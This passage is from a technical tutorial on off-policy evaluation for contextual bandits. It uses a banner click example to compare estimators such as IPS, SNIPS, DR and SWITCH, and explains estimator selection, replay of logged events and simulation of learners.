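The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. For "show A to everyone", it is 3,200 in the original log and 198 in the log with the 1% floor, so the second log is roughly as informative about the rule as a live test on 198 visitors.

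The effective sample size depends on the rule as well as the log, so anyone comparing several rules should compute it for each. For the rule that shows B to new visitors and A to returning ones, the original log has an effective sample size of 8,000. No threshold suits every comparison, but an effective sample size of 198 is too small to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point in a click rate of 8%, however many rows the log has.

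Effective sample size is only a rough guide to the standard error, because it does not depend on the outcomes. More seriously, it does not detect missing support. Suppose the site had shown A to every returning visitor and to no new visitor. The 5,000 visitors who saw A would all have a weight of 1, and the effective sample size would be 5,000, higher than in the original log. But the IPS estimate would be 6%, because it would include no clicks from new visitors. The average weight reveals the problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5.

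### Trading bias for variance

Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

SNIPS needs the same assumptions as IPS. Its small bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and it corrects for chance variation in how many visitors saw each action. The benefit depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. In the original log, IPS has a standard error of 0.41 points when estimating the click rate, but 1.45 points when estimating the share of visitors who do not click, because every extra visitor who happens to see A then adds a large number to the total. SNIPS has a standard error of 0.41 points either way.

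SNIPS relies on the weights averaging one, and *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that its estimate can be too high when the new policy chooses actions outside the logged support. In the log where no new visitor saw A, SNIPS gives 12%, the click rate of returning visitors alone.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that another correction is at least as good in large samples. It subtracts a constant $\beta$ from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

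$$\hat V_{\beta} = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i (r_i - \beta), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, wr)}{\text{Var}(w)}.$$

This is DR with a reward model that predicts $\beta$ for everyone. In large samples, SNIPS behaves as if $\beta$ were the true value of the rule, which is generally not the best choice. Jeunen and Gupta expect the gain to be larger when the new rule and the logging policy differ a lot, but they still consider SNIPS a convenient default for very small logs. For the banners, the best constant is 4.5%, which reduces the standard error only from 0.409 to 0.405 points. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report that their variant beat SNIPS in experiments, particularly when the model of the logging policy was wrong.

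Clipped IPS limits every weight to a maximum $M$:

$$\hat V_{\text{clip}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min(w_i, M)\, r_i.$$

Clipping reduces the variance, but if outcomes are never negative, it also biases the estimate downwards whenever it lowers the weight on an outcome that can be positive. Clipping at 2 in the original log would make each new visitor's click count as 2 instead of 5, and the estimate would fall to 6.8%. One theoretical suggestion is to set $M$ near $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 visitors that is 100, which would leave the weights in both banner logs unchanged.

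SWITCH, which Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proposed, uses the reward model for actions with large weights instead of shrinking them. With a threshold $\tau$, and $w(x,a)$ for the weight that action $a$ would have in context $x$, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{SWITCH}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[w_i r_i \mathbf{1}(w_i \le \tau) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)\,\mathbf{1}(w(x_i,a) > \tau)\Big].$$

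The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A threshold of zero gives the direct method and an infinite one gives IPS. SWITCH-DR replaces the IPS part with DR. The bias is the model's average error on the actions with large weights, so it depends on how accurate the model is where data are scarce. With a threshold of 2 and the crude banner model, SWITCH uses IPS for returning visitors, who contribute 6.0 points, and the model for new visitors, who contribute 0.5 × 10.4% = 5.2 points. The total of 11.2% is even further from the truth than the direct method's estimate, because the model's errors for the two groups no longer partly cancel.

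Wang and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias, which they calculate by assuming that the model is as wrong as possible on every action with a large weight. This rule would have rejected a threshold of 2 here. Even if the analyst knew that no click rate exceeded 20%, the bound on the bias would be 10 points, far more than the standard error of 0.41 that switching is meant to reduce.

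On ten classification datasets, SWITCH-DR with this threshold performed best overall among the estimators Wang and colleagues compared, which included IPS, DR, the direct method and versions with clipped weights. Its advantage grew when they replaced half the outcomes with coin tosses. Where the direct method worked badly, SWITCH-DR was about as accurate as IPS and DR.

The estimates below are for "show A to everyone" on the two banner logs, with clicks at their expected rates. The true value is 8%, and standard errors are in brackets, in percentage points.

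| Estimator | Log with A shown to 20% of new and 80% of returning visitors | Log with A shown to 1% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, model ignores visitor type | 10.4% (0.43) | 11.9% (0.46) |
| Direct method, model includes visitor type | 8.0% (0.40) | 8.0% (1.41) |
| IPS | 8.0% (0.41) | 8.0% (1.43) |
| SNIPS | 8.0% (0.41) | 8.0% (1.43) |
| IPS clipped at 2 | 6.8% (0.29) | 6.0% (0.24) |
| DR, model ignores visitor type | 8.0% (0.41) | 8.0% (1.51) |
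| SWITCH with threshold 2, model ignores visitor type | 11.2% (0.47) | 12.0% (0.46) |
| Effective sample size | 3,200 | 198 |

Clipped IPS has the smallest standard error in both logs, but it gives the wrong answer in both. In the second log, every unbiased estimator has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, including the direct method with the correct model. Only 50 new visitors saw A, so a more precise unbiased estimate would require outside assumptions.

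Wang and colleagues prove more generally that when contexts rarely repeat and the analyst has no reliable reward model, no estimator can improve on IPS or DR by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Doing better requires a good reward model or more randomization when the data is collected.

### Sample splitting and confidence intervals

The proof for DR assumed that the reward model did not depend on the cases it was scoring. A flexible model can violate this assumption by memorising the log. If it predicts every logged outcome perfectly, every correction in the DR formula is zero, and the estimate reduces to the direct method with an overfitted model. Reusing the data makes no practical difference for the crude banner model, which is an average over 5,000 visitors, but it can matter a great deal for a neural network or a deep decision tree.

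The usual solution is cross-fitting. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the analyst splits the log at random into two halves, fits the model on the first half and scores the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Every case then contributes to the estimate without being scored by a model fitted to its own outcome.

The confidence interval is computed from each case's contribution $\hat\phi_i$, which is $w_i r_i$ for IPS and the expression in square brackets for DR. The standard error is the standard deviation of these contributions divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For IPS in the original banner log, that gives 7.2% to 8.8%. If the analyst had to estimate the propensities, the DR interval is valid only if the product of the errors in the propensities and the reward model also shrinks faster than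 $1/\sqrt{n}$, according to Rawat.

These intervals assume that the average is roughly normally distributed, which may not hold when a few weights are huge. With the 1% floor, 13% of logs contain no click on A from a new visitor. In those logs, IPS gives about 6%, with an estimated standard error of 0.24 points and a 95% interval from 5.5% to 6.5%. The interval is narrow because the rare, heavily weighted clicks that would have widened it did not occur. The effective sample size is still 198 because it depends only on the weights, so readers can see from it that the estimate may be unreliable despite the narrow interval.

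Rawat describes a more cautious alternative for outcomes that are never negative, a lower bound that holds for any sample size. If no weighted outcome can exceed $c$, the bound at confidence level $1-\delta$ is

$$\hat V - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes. For IPS in the original log, $c$ is 5 and the 95% lower bound is 6.5%, compared with 7.3% from the normal approximation. With the 1% floor, $c$ is 100 and the last term alone is 8.6 points, so the bound falls below zero. That is a fair reflection of how little the log contains about new visitors and A.

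All of this assumes that the analyst chose the rule before looking at the log. If the analyst picks the rule with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, which is called the winner's curse.

### When a learner collected the log

If a learner collected the log, its propensities changed as outcomes came in. IPS and DR stay unbiased as long as the log has the propensities the learner used and they were never zero for an action the new rule would take. The one-line proof for IPS still applies to each round, conditional on the earlier rounds. But simple averages become biased, and the standard confidence intervals become unreliable.

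Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and a learner tries it once and then tries it again only if the first attempt succeeded. Half of all runs end with an observed success rate of 0%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 100%, which averages 37.5%. This is below the true rate because a learner whose first attempt fails never collects the data that would have corrected its estimate. A direct method that uses such averages as its reward model will therefore underestimate the action on average, even though the model has the right form.

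Confidence intervals are harder to construct because the rows of the log are no longer independent, and some are much noisier than others. Suppose 8% of visitors click on A when shown it, and the learner shows A with probability 0.5 to the first 5,000 visitors and 0.05 to the next 5,000. The IPS estimate has a standard error of 0.93 percentage points over the whole log but only 0.55 over the first 5,000 visitors, so including the second half makes it less precise.

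Adaptively weighted estimators avoid this by giving noisy rounds less influence. The general form, which *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* develops for logs with contexts, is

$$\hat V_h = \frac{\sum_t h_t\,\hat\phi_t}{\sum_t h_t},$$

where $\hat\phi_t$ is the DR contribution of round $t$. The weight $h_t$ and the reward model for round $t$ may use earlier rounds, but not the outcome of round $t$ itself. Each weighted error then still averages zero, although dividing by the sum of the weights can introduce a small bias.

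A natural choice for $h_t$ is one over the estimated standard deviation of the round's contribution, which in the example reduces the standard error from 0.93 to 0.60 points. Using one over the variance would reduce it further, to 0.53, but rounds with high propensities would then dominate the total. With the standard deviation, every round contributes equally to the variance, which helps make the estimate approximately normal and the usual confidence interval valid.

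The propensities may also never stabilise. LinUCB, a popular version of UCB, assumes that outcomes are linear in the context. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show that LinUCB's choices may never stabilise when this assumption is wrong, and give examples of bandit algorithms that oscillate or converge to different limits in different runs. Ordinary confidence intervals can then be invalid even for a very long log.

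Guo and Xu's estimator weights by inverse propensities and does not need a correct reward model. It requires the inverse propensities, suitably scaled, to converge as the log grows. They find that convergence is more likely for learners whose action probabilities vary smoothly with estimated rewards than for those that switch abruptly to the action with the highest estimate. The estimator's confidence intervals had reliable coverage in their simulations, including one based on data from the first HeartSteps trial.

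An exploration floor keeps the weights bounded but does not guarantee that the probabilities converge. An analyst can partly check for convergence by plotting the stored propensities for similar contexts over time, but can't tell from a single run whether the probabilities would converge to different values in another run.

### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

The estimates for "show A to everyone" from the original log range from 6.8% to 11.2%. An analyst who did not know the true click rates would have to choose among them without being able to compare their errors, because calculating an error requires the true value. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses DR as its main estimator for fixed policies and lists conclusions that depend on the choice of estimator as a known problem in the field.

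One approach is to build a similar problem, out of the same log, whose answer the analyst can check. In 2023, Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues, in *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a method called PAS-IF that does this in four steps:

1. Train a rule that splits the log at random into two parts, with probabilities that depend on the context and the action. One part looks as if one policy had collected it, and the other as if a different policy had.
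2. Adjust the rule until the weights between these two pseudo-policies resemble the weights between the real new policy and the real logging policy. About 20% of the rows go to the part that stands in for the new policy.
3. Apply each candidate estimator to the larger part, and compare its answer with the plain average outcome in the smaller part.
4. Repeat on resampled logs and choose the estimator with the lowest average squared error.

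Udagawa and colleagues compared PAS-IF with a simpler way of choosing an estimator, which treats one of several past logging policies as if it were the new one. In simulations with 2,000 cases, ten actions and 21 candidate estimators, PAS-IF chose much better estimators, especially when the new policy was very different from the logging policies. When the chosen estimators were used to pick the best of 20 policies, the policy picked using PAS-IF had a value 0.8% below that of the best policy, compared with 3.4% below for the simpler approach.

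PAS-IF was also tested on 40,985 observations from an online shop that had assigned coupons with three different policies. Each policy's value was estimated using only the data from the other two. The estimators that PAS-IF chose had mean squared errors 161%, 69% and 189% above that of the best candidate, compared with 176%, 183% and 358% for the simpler approach. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the estimators was low, between 0.00 and 0.34.

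Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, adapt cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between prediction models. Their method holds out part of the log and uses an unbiased estimator, either IPS or DR, to produce a reference value from it. It works as follows:

1. Split the log at random into two parts, giving more data to whichever of the candidate and the reference estimator is noisier.
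2. Compute the candidate's estimate on one part and the reference estimate on the other, and record the squared difference.
3. Repeat for ten random splits and average the differences.
4. Add one standard error to each candidate's average, so that a candidate does not win by luck, and choose the lowest.
5. Apply the chosen estimator to the whole log.

If the original banner log is split into equal halves, with IPS as the reference, the squared difference would average about 0.7 squared points for IPS. It would average more than 6 for the direct method with the crude model, because that method's 2.4-point bias appears in every split. The procedure would therefore correctly reject the direct method.

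Cief and colleagues tested cross-validation on nine classification datasets, with 500 runs per dataset. When choosing among IPS, the direct method and DR, cross-validation avoided the worst estimator and was more accurate on average than PAS-IF and SLOPE, an older method that requires the analyst to order the candidates by variance. PAS-IF tended to choose the direct method even when it performed poorly. Cross-validation with a DR reference did well even with a target policy for which DR was not the best candidate.

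They then used it to choose both the estimator and its settings, such as the clipping limit or the SWITCH threshold, across 90 combinations of dataset, logging policy and target policy. The mean squared error was about a tenth of PAS-IF's.

The reference estimator has to be unbiased. Cief and colleagues found that a biased reference tends to favour candidates with a similar bias, which makes it unreliable. Cross-validation therefore needs correct propensities and support, as IPS does. If the log has no data on an action the new rule would take, the reference has the same gap as the candidates. The evidence is also limited to datasets with at most 10,000 logged cases and little noise in the outcomes. Clicks are much noisier, and in the log with the 1% floor the reference would often miss the few clicks that matter. An effective sample size in the low hundreds is a reason to collect more data,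 whichever estimator the procedure picks.

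## Replaying logged events to a learner

IPS and DR score each logged case separately. That works for a fixed rule, but a learner's choice for its 500th visitor depends on what happened with the first 499.

IPS can in principle treat a whole run of $T$ rounds as one case, whose weight is the product of the weights in its rounds, but Dudík and colleagues show why this fails. Suppose the logging policy picks uniformly among $K$ actions and the learner's choice is a deterministic function of its history and the context. A logged run then has weight $K^T$ if it agrees with the learner in every round, and zero otherwise. With two banners and runs of 20 visitors, a log of 10,000 visitors contains 500 runs, each with about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the learner throughout, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero. The variance of the estimate is of order $TK^T/n$, which replay reduces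 to about $KT/n$.

Two other shortcuts are also flawed. One is to train the learner on 70% of the log and test the resulting rule on the rest. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) object in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a learner running live would have collected different training data. The other is to reweight each logged outcome before the learner sees it. Seldin notes that with uniform logging, this expands the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and $K$. The evaluator then has to modify the learner to handle the wider range, so the result describes the modified learner.

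### The replay algorithm

Replay, as Li and colleagues set it out, needs a log in which the logging policy chose uniformly at random. It works as follows:

1. Start the learner with an empty history.
2. Take the next logged event and give the learner only its context.
3. See which action the learner picks.
4. If it is the logged action, reveal the outcome, add the event to the learner's history and count the reward.
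5. If it is a different action, discard the event and leave the learner exactly as it was.
6. Stop after $T$ retained events and divide the total reward by $T$.

Suppose the site had shown A or B by coin flip. The learner estimates the click rate for each combination of banner and visitor type as (clicks + 1)/(showings + 2), which starts at 1/2. It shows the banner with the higher estimate, or A if they are equal.

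| Event | Visitor | Logged banner | Click | Estimates for A and B | Learner picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | A | No | 1/2, 1/2 | A | Keep; A falls to 1/3 for new visitors |
| 2 | Returning | B | No | 1/2, 1/2 | A | Discard |
| 3 | New | B | Yes | 1/3, 1/2 | B | Keep; B rises to 2/3 for new visitors |
| 4 | Returning | A | Yes | 1/2, 1/2 | A | Keep; A rises to 2/3 for returning visitors |
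| 5 | New | A | No | 1/3, 2/3 | B | Discard |
| 6 | Returning | B | Yes | 2/3, 1/2 | A | Discard |

The replay keeps three events, two of them with clicks, so the click rate is 67%, but three events are too few for a reliable estimate. Event 6 has a click, but the replay must withhold that event from the learner because, in a live run, the learner would have shown A to that visitor and learned nothing about B.

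### Why a replayed run resembles a live one

A uniform logging policy over $K$ actions matches the learner's choice with probability $1/K$, regardless of that choice, the context and the history. Dropping the mismatches therefore doesn't favour any kind of visitor, and the outcome of a retained event is a draw from the usual distribution for that context and action. The first retained event has the same distribution as the first round of a live run. Given the same first round, the second retained event has the same distribution as the second live round, and the same holds for each later round, given the rounds before it.

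Li and colleagues prove by induction that every history of length $T$ has the same probability under replay as in a live run. Replay therefore gives unbiased estimates of any statistic of the history, including the average reward and how often the learner takes each action. The proof requires events to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If showing a banner to one visitor affected the next visitor, skipping events would change what the learner saw.

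With $K$ actions, retaining $T$ events takes $KT$ logged events on average, and at most $2K(T + \ln(1/\delta))$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For example, retaining 50,000 events with 20 actions takes a million logged events on average, and two million are almost always enough.

In practice, analysts often replay the whole log and average the rewards over however many events the learner retained. That number is random, with an average of $L/K$ for a log of $L$ events. Since a learner's value depends on its horizon, the result mixes values for slightly different horizons and is only approximately unbiased for any one of them. The horizon usually varies little. With a million events and 20 actions, the learner retains between 49,570 and 50,430 events in about 95% of logs.

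### When one replay is not enough

For a fixed rule, Li and colleagues prove that the error of replay shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{K/L}$. No such guarantee holds for learners in general, and they give a counterexample. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1 and action 2 always gives 0. Each context is heads or tails with equal probability. If the first context is heads, the learner takes action 1 forever, and otherwise it takes action 2 forever. Its expected average reward is 0.5, but every run averages either 0 or 1, so the estimate is wrong by 0.5 however long the log is.

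Replay results can vary from run to run because the learner itself is unpredictable, and a live run would be equally so. The analyst can replay several times and average the results. If the analyst cuts the log into $m$ separate parts, the error from this variation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, but each run is shorter. Reshuffling the whole log keeps the runs long, but they share the same events, so averaging can't remove the noise in the log itself. The spread between runs is also worth reporting, because a company that deploys the learner will get only one run.

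Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012) show in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* that a single replay can accurately estimate the value of a policy that picks one of the stages the learner passed through in that run and behaves as the learner did at that stage. The estimate applies only to the rules learned in that run, and another run may produce different ones.

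### The test on Yahoo!'s front page

Li and colleagues compared replay with live traffic on the Today Module, a panel on Yahoo!'s front page that highlights one news article at a time. They split visitors into groups by browser cookie. One group saw articles picked at random from a pool of about 20. This group produced about 40 million events between 1 and 10 November 2009.

The first test used a policy that did not depend on the replayed events. In a second bucket, an existing algorithm re-estimated each article's click rate every five minutes and showed the article with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues extracted the sequence of winning articles and replayed it on the random bucket's events. The replayed click rates were very close to the live ones, for individual articles and for each day overall, and the error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

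A user who keeps seeing the same article may become less likely to click on it, and such repeats are more common under a policy that sticks with one article than under random choice. They therefore counted a user's consecutive views of the same article as a single visit.

They next checked how much replay estimates vary for learners. They took more than 4 million visits from a single day, drew a random half of them 100 times and replayed three learners on each half. The average click rates, scaled by a secret constant, were 1.27 for epsilon-greedy, 1.33 for UCB and 1.39 for LinUCB. The standard deviation was about 2.4% of the average for epsilon-greedy and below 1.5% for the other two, so the counterexample seems to be unusual. Because all the data came from one day, these figures leave out variation between days.

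The most direct test compared three live versions of epsilon-greedy with their replays. One estimated a single click rate for each article, one estimated each article's click rate separately for 18 groups defined by age and gender, and one fitted a logistic regression on user features for each article. Each had its own live bucket with at least 2 million views a day.

The replayed and live rates were not directly comparable, because Yahoo! sometimes forced an article onto the page without logging it. Li and colleagues therefore divided the replayed rate by the live rate for each learner on each day. If replay is accurate apart from such interventions, this ratio should be the same for every learner on a given day, though it may change from day to day.

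| Learners compared | Period | Slope relating their ratios | Standard deviation of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate and 18 groups | 16 days in May 2009 | 1.019 | 0.056 |
| Single rate and logistic regression | 18 days in May and June 2010 | 1.113 | 0.075 |

A slope of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares learners reliably, and the results for the first pair support this well. The second slope suggests that replay's estimate for one learner was off by about 11% relative to the other. That error is larger than the 4% gap between UCB and LinUCB in the stability test, so these results do not show that replay can tell which of two similarly performing learners is better. The live learners also updated on data from the random bucket, which makes the test less informative about learners that learn only from the outcomes of their own choices.

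Replay is fast enough to run on logs with tens of millions of events. *contextual* (van Emden and Kaptein, 2018) presents an R package that compared seven policies on 45,811,883 logged events within 24 hours, partially replicating an earlier news recommendation study.

### Logs with unequal propensities

Plain replay goes wrong if the logging policy was not uniform. On the original banner log, a learner that ignores visitor type would compute misleading averages of 10.4% for A and 9.2% for B, and would settle on A. Replay would estimate its click rate at close to 10.4%, but the live rate would be 8%.

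Rejection sampling corrects this by discarding events at random so that the rest look as if a uniform policy had logged them. The analyst keeps each event with probability $p_{\min}/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the event's propensity and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest propensity of any action. In the banner log, the analyst keeps every event with a propensity of 0.2 and a quarter of those with 0.8. This leaves about 1,000 events for each combination of banner and visitor type, or about 4,000 in total, and replay retains half of them.

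| Log of 10,000 visitors | Events left after rejection sampling | Steps the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Propensities of 0.2 and 0.8 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Propensities of 0.01 and 0.99 | 200 | 100 |

If the learner randomises, the analyst can discard fewer events by accepting each one with probability $c\,\pi(a \mid x,h)/p$, where $\pi(a \mid x,h)$ is the learner's probability of taking the logged action, $p$ is the logging policy's probability of taking it, and $c$ is a constant small enough to keep the acceptance probability at or below 1. When the learner's probabilities equal the logging policy's, $c$ can be 1 and the analyst accepts every event.

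Dudík and colleagues' 2012 paper proposes two further improvements. First, rejected events still contribute to the reward estimate through a doubly robust formula, even though the learner never sees them. Second, $c$ can be slightly larger than is safe, which gives longer runs but introduces some bias that can build up, because an early distortion in what the learner sees affects its later choices.

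Dudík and colleagues later tested this estimator on 40,000 news articles, using 80% for the evaluation. The learner had to assign each article to one of four categories over 300 rounds. The logging policy favoured correct answers and gave some actions propensities as low as about 1%. They computed the true average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 2,000 simulated runs with all the answers available. The parameter $q$ is roughly the share of events for which $c$ may exceed its safe value.

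| Method | Typical error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Replay with rejection sampling | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| New estimator, $q$ = 0 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| New estimator, $q$ = 1% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| New estimator, $q$ = 5% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| New estimator, $q$ = 10% | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Allowing a little bias halved the error compared with rejection sampling, but the error rose eightfold between $q$ = 5% and $q$ = 10%. Dudík and colleagues leave open how to choose $q$ in practice. Rejection sampling also used up the log quickly, getting only one run of 300 rounds out of about 32,000 events and failing to complete a run of 500.

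### Short runs and time acceleration

Even when the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random from $K$ options, replay keeps only about one event in $K$. With a million events and 20 actions, about 50,000 steps remain, so the estimate applies to a deployment with about 50,000 visitors.

This can reverse a decision. Suppose the earlier learner flips a coin for its first 1,000 visitors and then settles, and the site expects 4,000 visitors and has a coin-flip log of 4,000 events. Replay gives the learner 2,000 steps, over which it averages 9.5%, less than the current system's 9.8%. Over 4,000 live visitors, it would average about 10.25% and beat the current system.

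Short runs also favour learners that learn quickly over those that end up with better rules. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) illustrate this in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* with ten simulated news items and 20,000 visitors. UCB ignores the context and learns quickly, while LinUCB has a better model but learns slowly. Replaying a log of 20,000 visitors would stop after about 2,000 steps, too early to show how the two compare over 20,000.

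Published replays are often short. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025), for example, reports click rates after 2,000 rounds on data from a fashion retailer. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* uses only the shape and order of replayed learning curves, not their magnitudes. This is sensible, but the order is also valid only for the length of the replay.

A longer log fixes the problem if nothing changes over time. It doesn't help if the available actions keep changing, as they do in news recommendation, where an article stays active for between a few hours and two days. Suppose a pool of 20 articles stays the same for 100,000 visits. A live learner has all 100,000 visits in which to find the best article and benefit from it, but a replayed learner has 5,000. Another month of logs only adds other articles, with the same shortage of visits for each pool. Nicol and colleagues call this time acceleration,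 because the world changes $K$ times faster for the replayed learner than it does in reality.

They think time acceleration is the most likely reason why an algorithm that ignored context and worked much like UCB won a public replay challenge on Yahoo! data. This bias usually makes a learner look worse than it is, because the learner has less time to benefit from what it has learned.

Their remedy uses the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws new samples from existing data:

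1. From a log of $T$ events with $K$ actions, draw $KT$ events at random with replacement.
2. Add a little random noise to the contexts, because each event now appears about $K$ times and the learner might otherwise memorise it.
3. Replay the learner on the enlarged log, which leaves it about $T$ steps.
4. Repeat many times, then average the results and use their spread to measure uncertainty.

In simulations with LinUCB, the bootstrap had much smaller errors than plain replay, and the added noise was important when the log was small. Nicol and colleagues also tested it on Yahoo! data, which they divided into about 630 portions, each with a fixed pool of articles. They treated the replay estimate from each full portion as the true value, then tried to recover it from only one event in $K$. The bootstrap was clearly more accurate than plain replay, which tended to underestimate UCB's click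 rate on small portions. The test shows that the bootstrap can make up for missing data, but Nicol and colleagues did not compare its estimates with live results.

The method assumes that nothing changes within a portion, and the theory covers only algorithms whose policy has stopped changing. Resampling also can't add information. If 20 visitors saw an article and three clicked by luck, its click rate will be about 15% in the resampled logs. A learner that settles on that article would get credit for clicks it would not receive live, so the bootstrap can make a learner look better than it is.

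### Queues of outcomes

Another way to lengthen the run is to stop discarding events. Mandel, Liu and colleagues proposed this for bandit problems without context in *The Queue Method* (2015). The evaluator sorts the logged outcomes into one queue per action. When the learner picks an action, it receives the next outcome in that queue, and the run ends when it picks an action whose queue is empty.

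One study compared the queue method with rejection sampling on data from 4,396 students playing an educational game, where the actions were ten ways to adjust the difficulty. With UCB, the queue method lasted much longer before running out of data. With Thompson sampling it lasted only slightly longer, because rejection sampling can use the learner's own randomness.

The queue method doesn't need propensities, but each queue must be a fair sample of its action's outcomes. With one queue per banner, replaying the banner log would reproduce the same misleading averages. Sorting by visitor type as well as banner fixes this here because the site chose banners at random within each type, but it can't correct for unrecorded confounders.

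Suppose the site does sort by both, and the learner flips a coin for 1,000 visitors before settling. If it settles on the best rule, it draws on the two queues with 4,000 outcomes each and lasts about 8,500 visitors, compared with 2,000 under rejection sampling. If it settles on the wrong banner for one kind of visitor, that queue has only 1,000 outcomes and the run ends after about 2,500. Past that point, only the runs that settled on the best rule continue, so their average overstates the learner's value. Mandel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results only up to a length that nearly all runs reach, such as 95% or 99%.

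"Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" (2016) extends the queue method to problems in which actions affect later situations, using one queue of logged events for each combination of situation and action. It also adapts rejection sampling to work within each situation. In tests on data from 11,550 players of a game, there was little reason to prefer queues unless the logging probabilities were unknown. When there were many situations, runs often had to stop because they reached one with little data.

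The same difficulty arises in a bandit problem with detailed contexts, because almost every visitor is unique and most queues would hold a single outcome. *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Abensur, Balashov and colleagues, 2019) describes a compromise from the content recommendation company Outbrain. When the learner picks an action, the evaluator draws an outcome from randomly logged events with the same action and context within a chosen period around that moment. This lets the learner use every visitor and limits the error from changing click rates, but the contexts must be coarse enough to recur within the period.

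Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to group similar situations, then apply rejection sampling within each group. They measure how long the simulation lasts and how closely its learning curve matches a live learner's. In a small navigation task, their method lasted for 16 of 50 training periods with an error of 0.20, close to the 0.17 achieved with the correct groups. Versions that ignored the groups or the action probabilities lasted all 50 periods but were much less accurate, with errors between 1.1 and 1.5.

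Most of these methods stop when the relevant data run out. A simulator fitted to the log can run indefinitely, but one that Mandel and colleagues fitted to 100 logged samples from a small test problem made the learner appear to learn much faster than it did.

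## Building a simulator and running the learner in it

A simulator can supply an outcome for any action the learner picks, but the evaluator first has to decide what outcome each action would have produced, including actions with little data in the log.

### The steps and the choices in them

For the banner site, simulating a learner over 10,000 visitors could go like this:

1. Draw a visitor, who is new or returning with equal probability, and give the learner that context.
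2. Let the learner pick a banner.
3. Look up the click rate assigned to that banner and kind of visitor, such as 4% for A and new visitors.
4. Draw a click with that probability.
5. Hold the outcome back for as long as it would take to arrive in deployment, then let the learner update.
6. After 10,000 visitors, record the average click rate.
7. Start again with an empty history, repeat many times and average the results.
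8. Put the current system through the same steps, along with an oracle, a rule that knows the true click rates and always picks the best banner.

The contexts in step 1 can be invented or real. *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) used real ones to test learners that choose ads. Each hour, the learner received about 13,000 logged page visits and chose among the ads eligible for each visit, 1,364 on average. With so many actions, replay would have discarded nearly every event. Real contexts preserve the mix of visitors and how their features occur together, but only for the period the log covers.

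For clicks, the click rate also determines the noise. For a numerical outcome such as a step count, the builder has to choose how much the outcome varies around its average, and too little noise makes any learner seem to learn faster than it would in practice.

The horizon should be the number of cases expected in deployment, since a learner's value depends on it. The delay in step 5 can matter just as much. In a simulation by Chapelle and Li, learners chose among ten items for a million steps, and now and then a new item replaced an old one. They varied how often the learners received their outcomes, and averaged the regret over 100 runs:

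| Outcomes arrive every | Regret of UCB | Regret of Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 100 steps | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 steps | 226,220 | 59,256 |

Delayed updates hurt UCB more than Thompson sampling because UCB is deterministic. Until new outcomes arrive, UCB repeats the same choice, even if it is a poor one, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices over several items. If the real system updates once an hour, a simulator that updates after every step would hide most of this effect.

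More runs make the result more precise. The learner that flips a coin for 1,000 visitors and then settles on one action has a value of 9.5% over 2,000 visitors. Its average click rate in a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, more than twice the 0.3-point gap to the current system. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard error to about 0.07 points, which is small enough to detect the gap.

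An evaluator can get the same precision from fewer runs by scoring the learner on the true click probabilities of the ads it chose, as Chapelle and Li did. The learner still sees simulated clicks, but the score no longer includes the luck of individual clicks. For the banner learner, this would reduce the standard deviation of a run to less than 0.2 points, so the evaluator would need less than a tenth as many runs.

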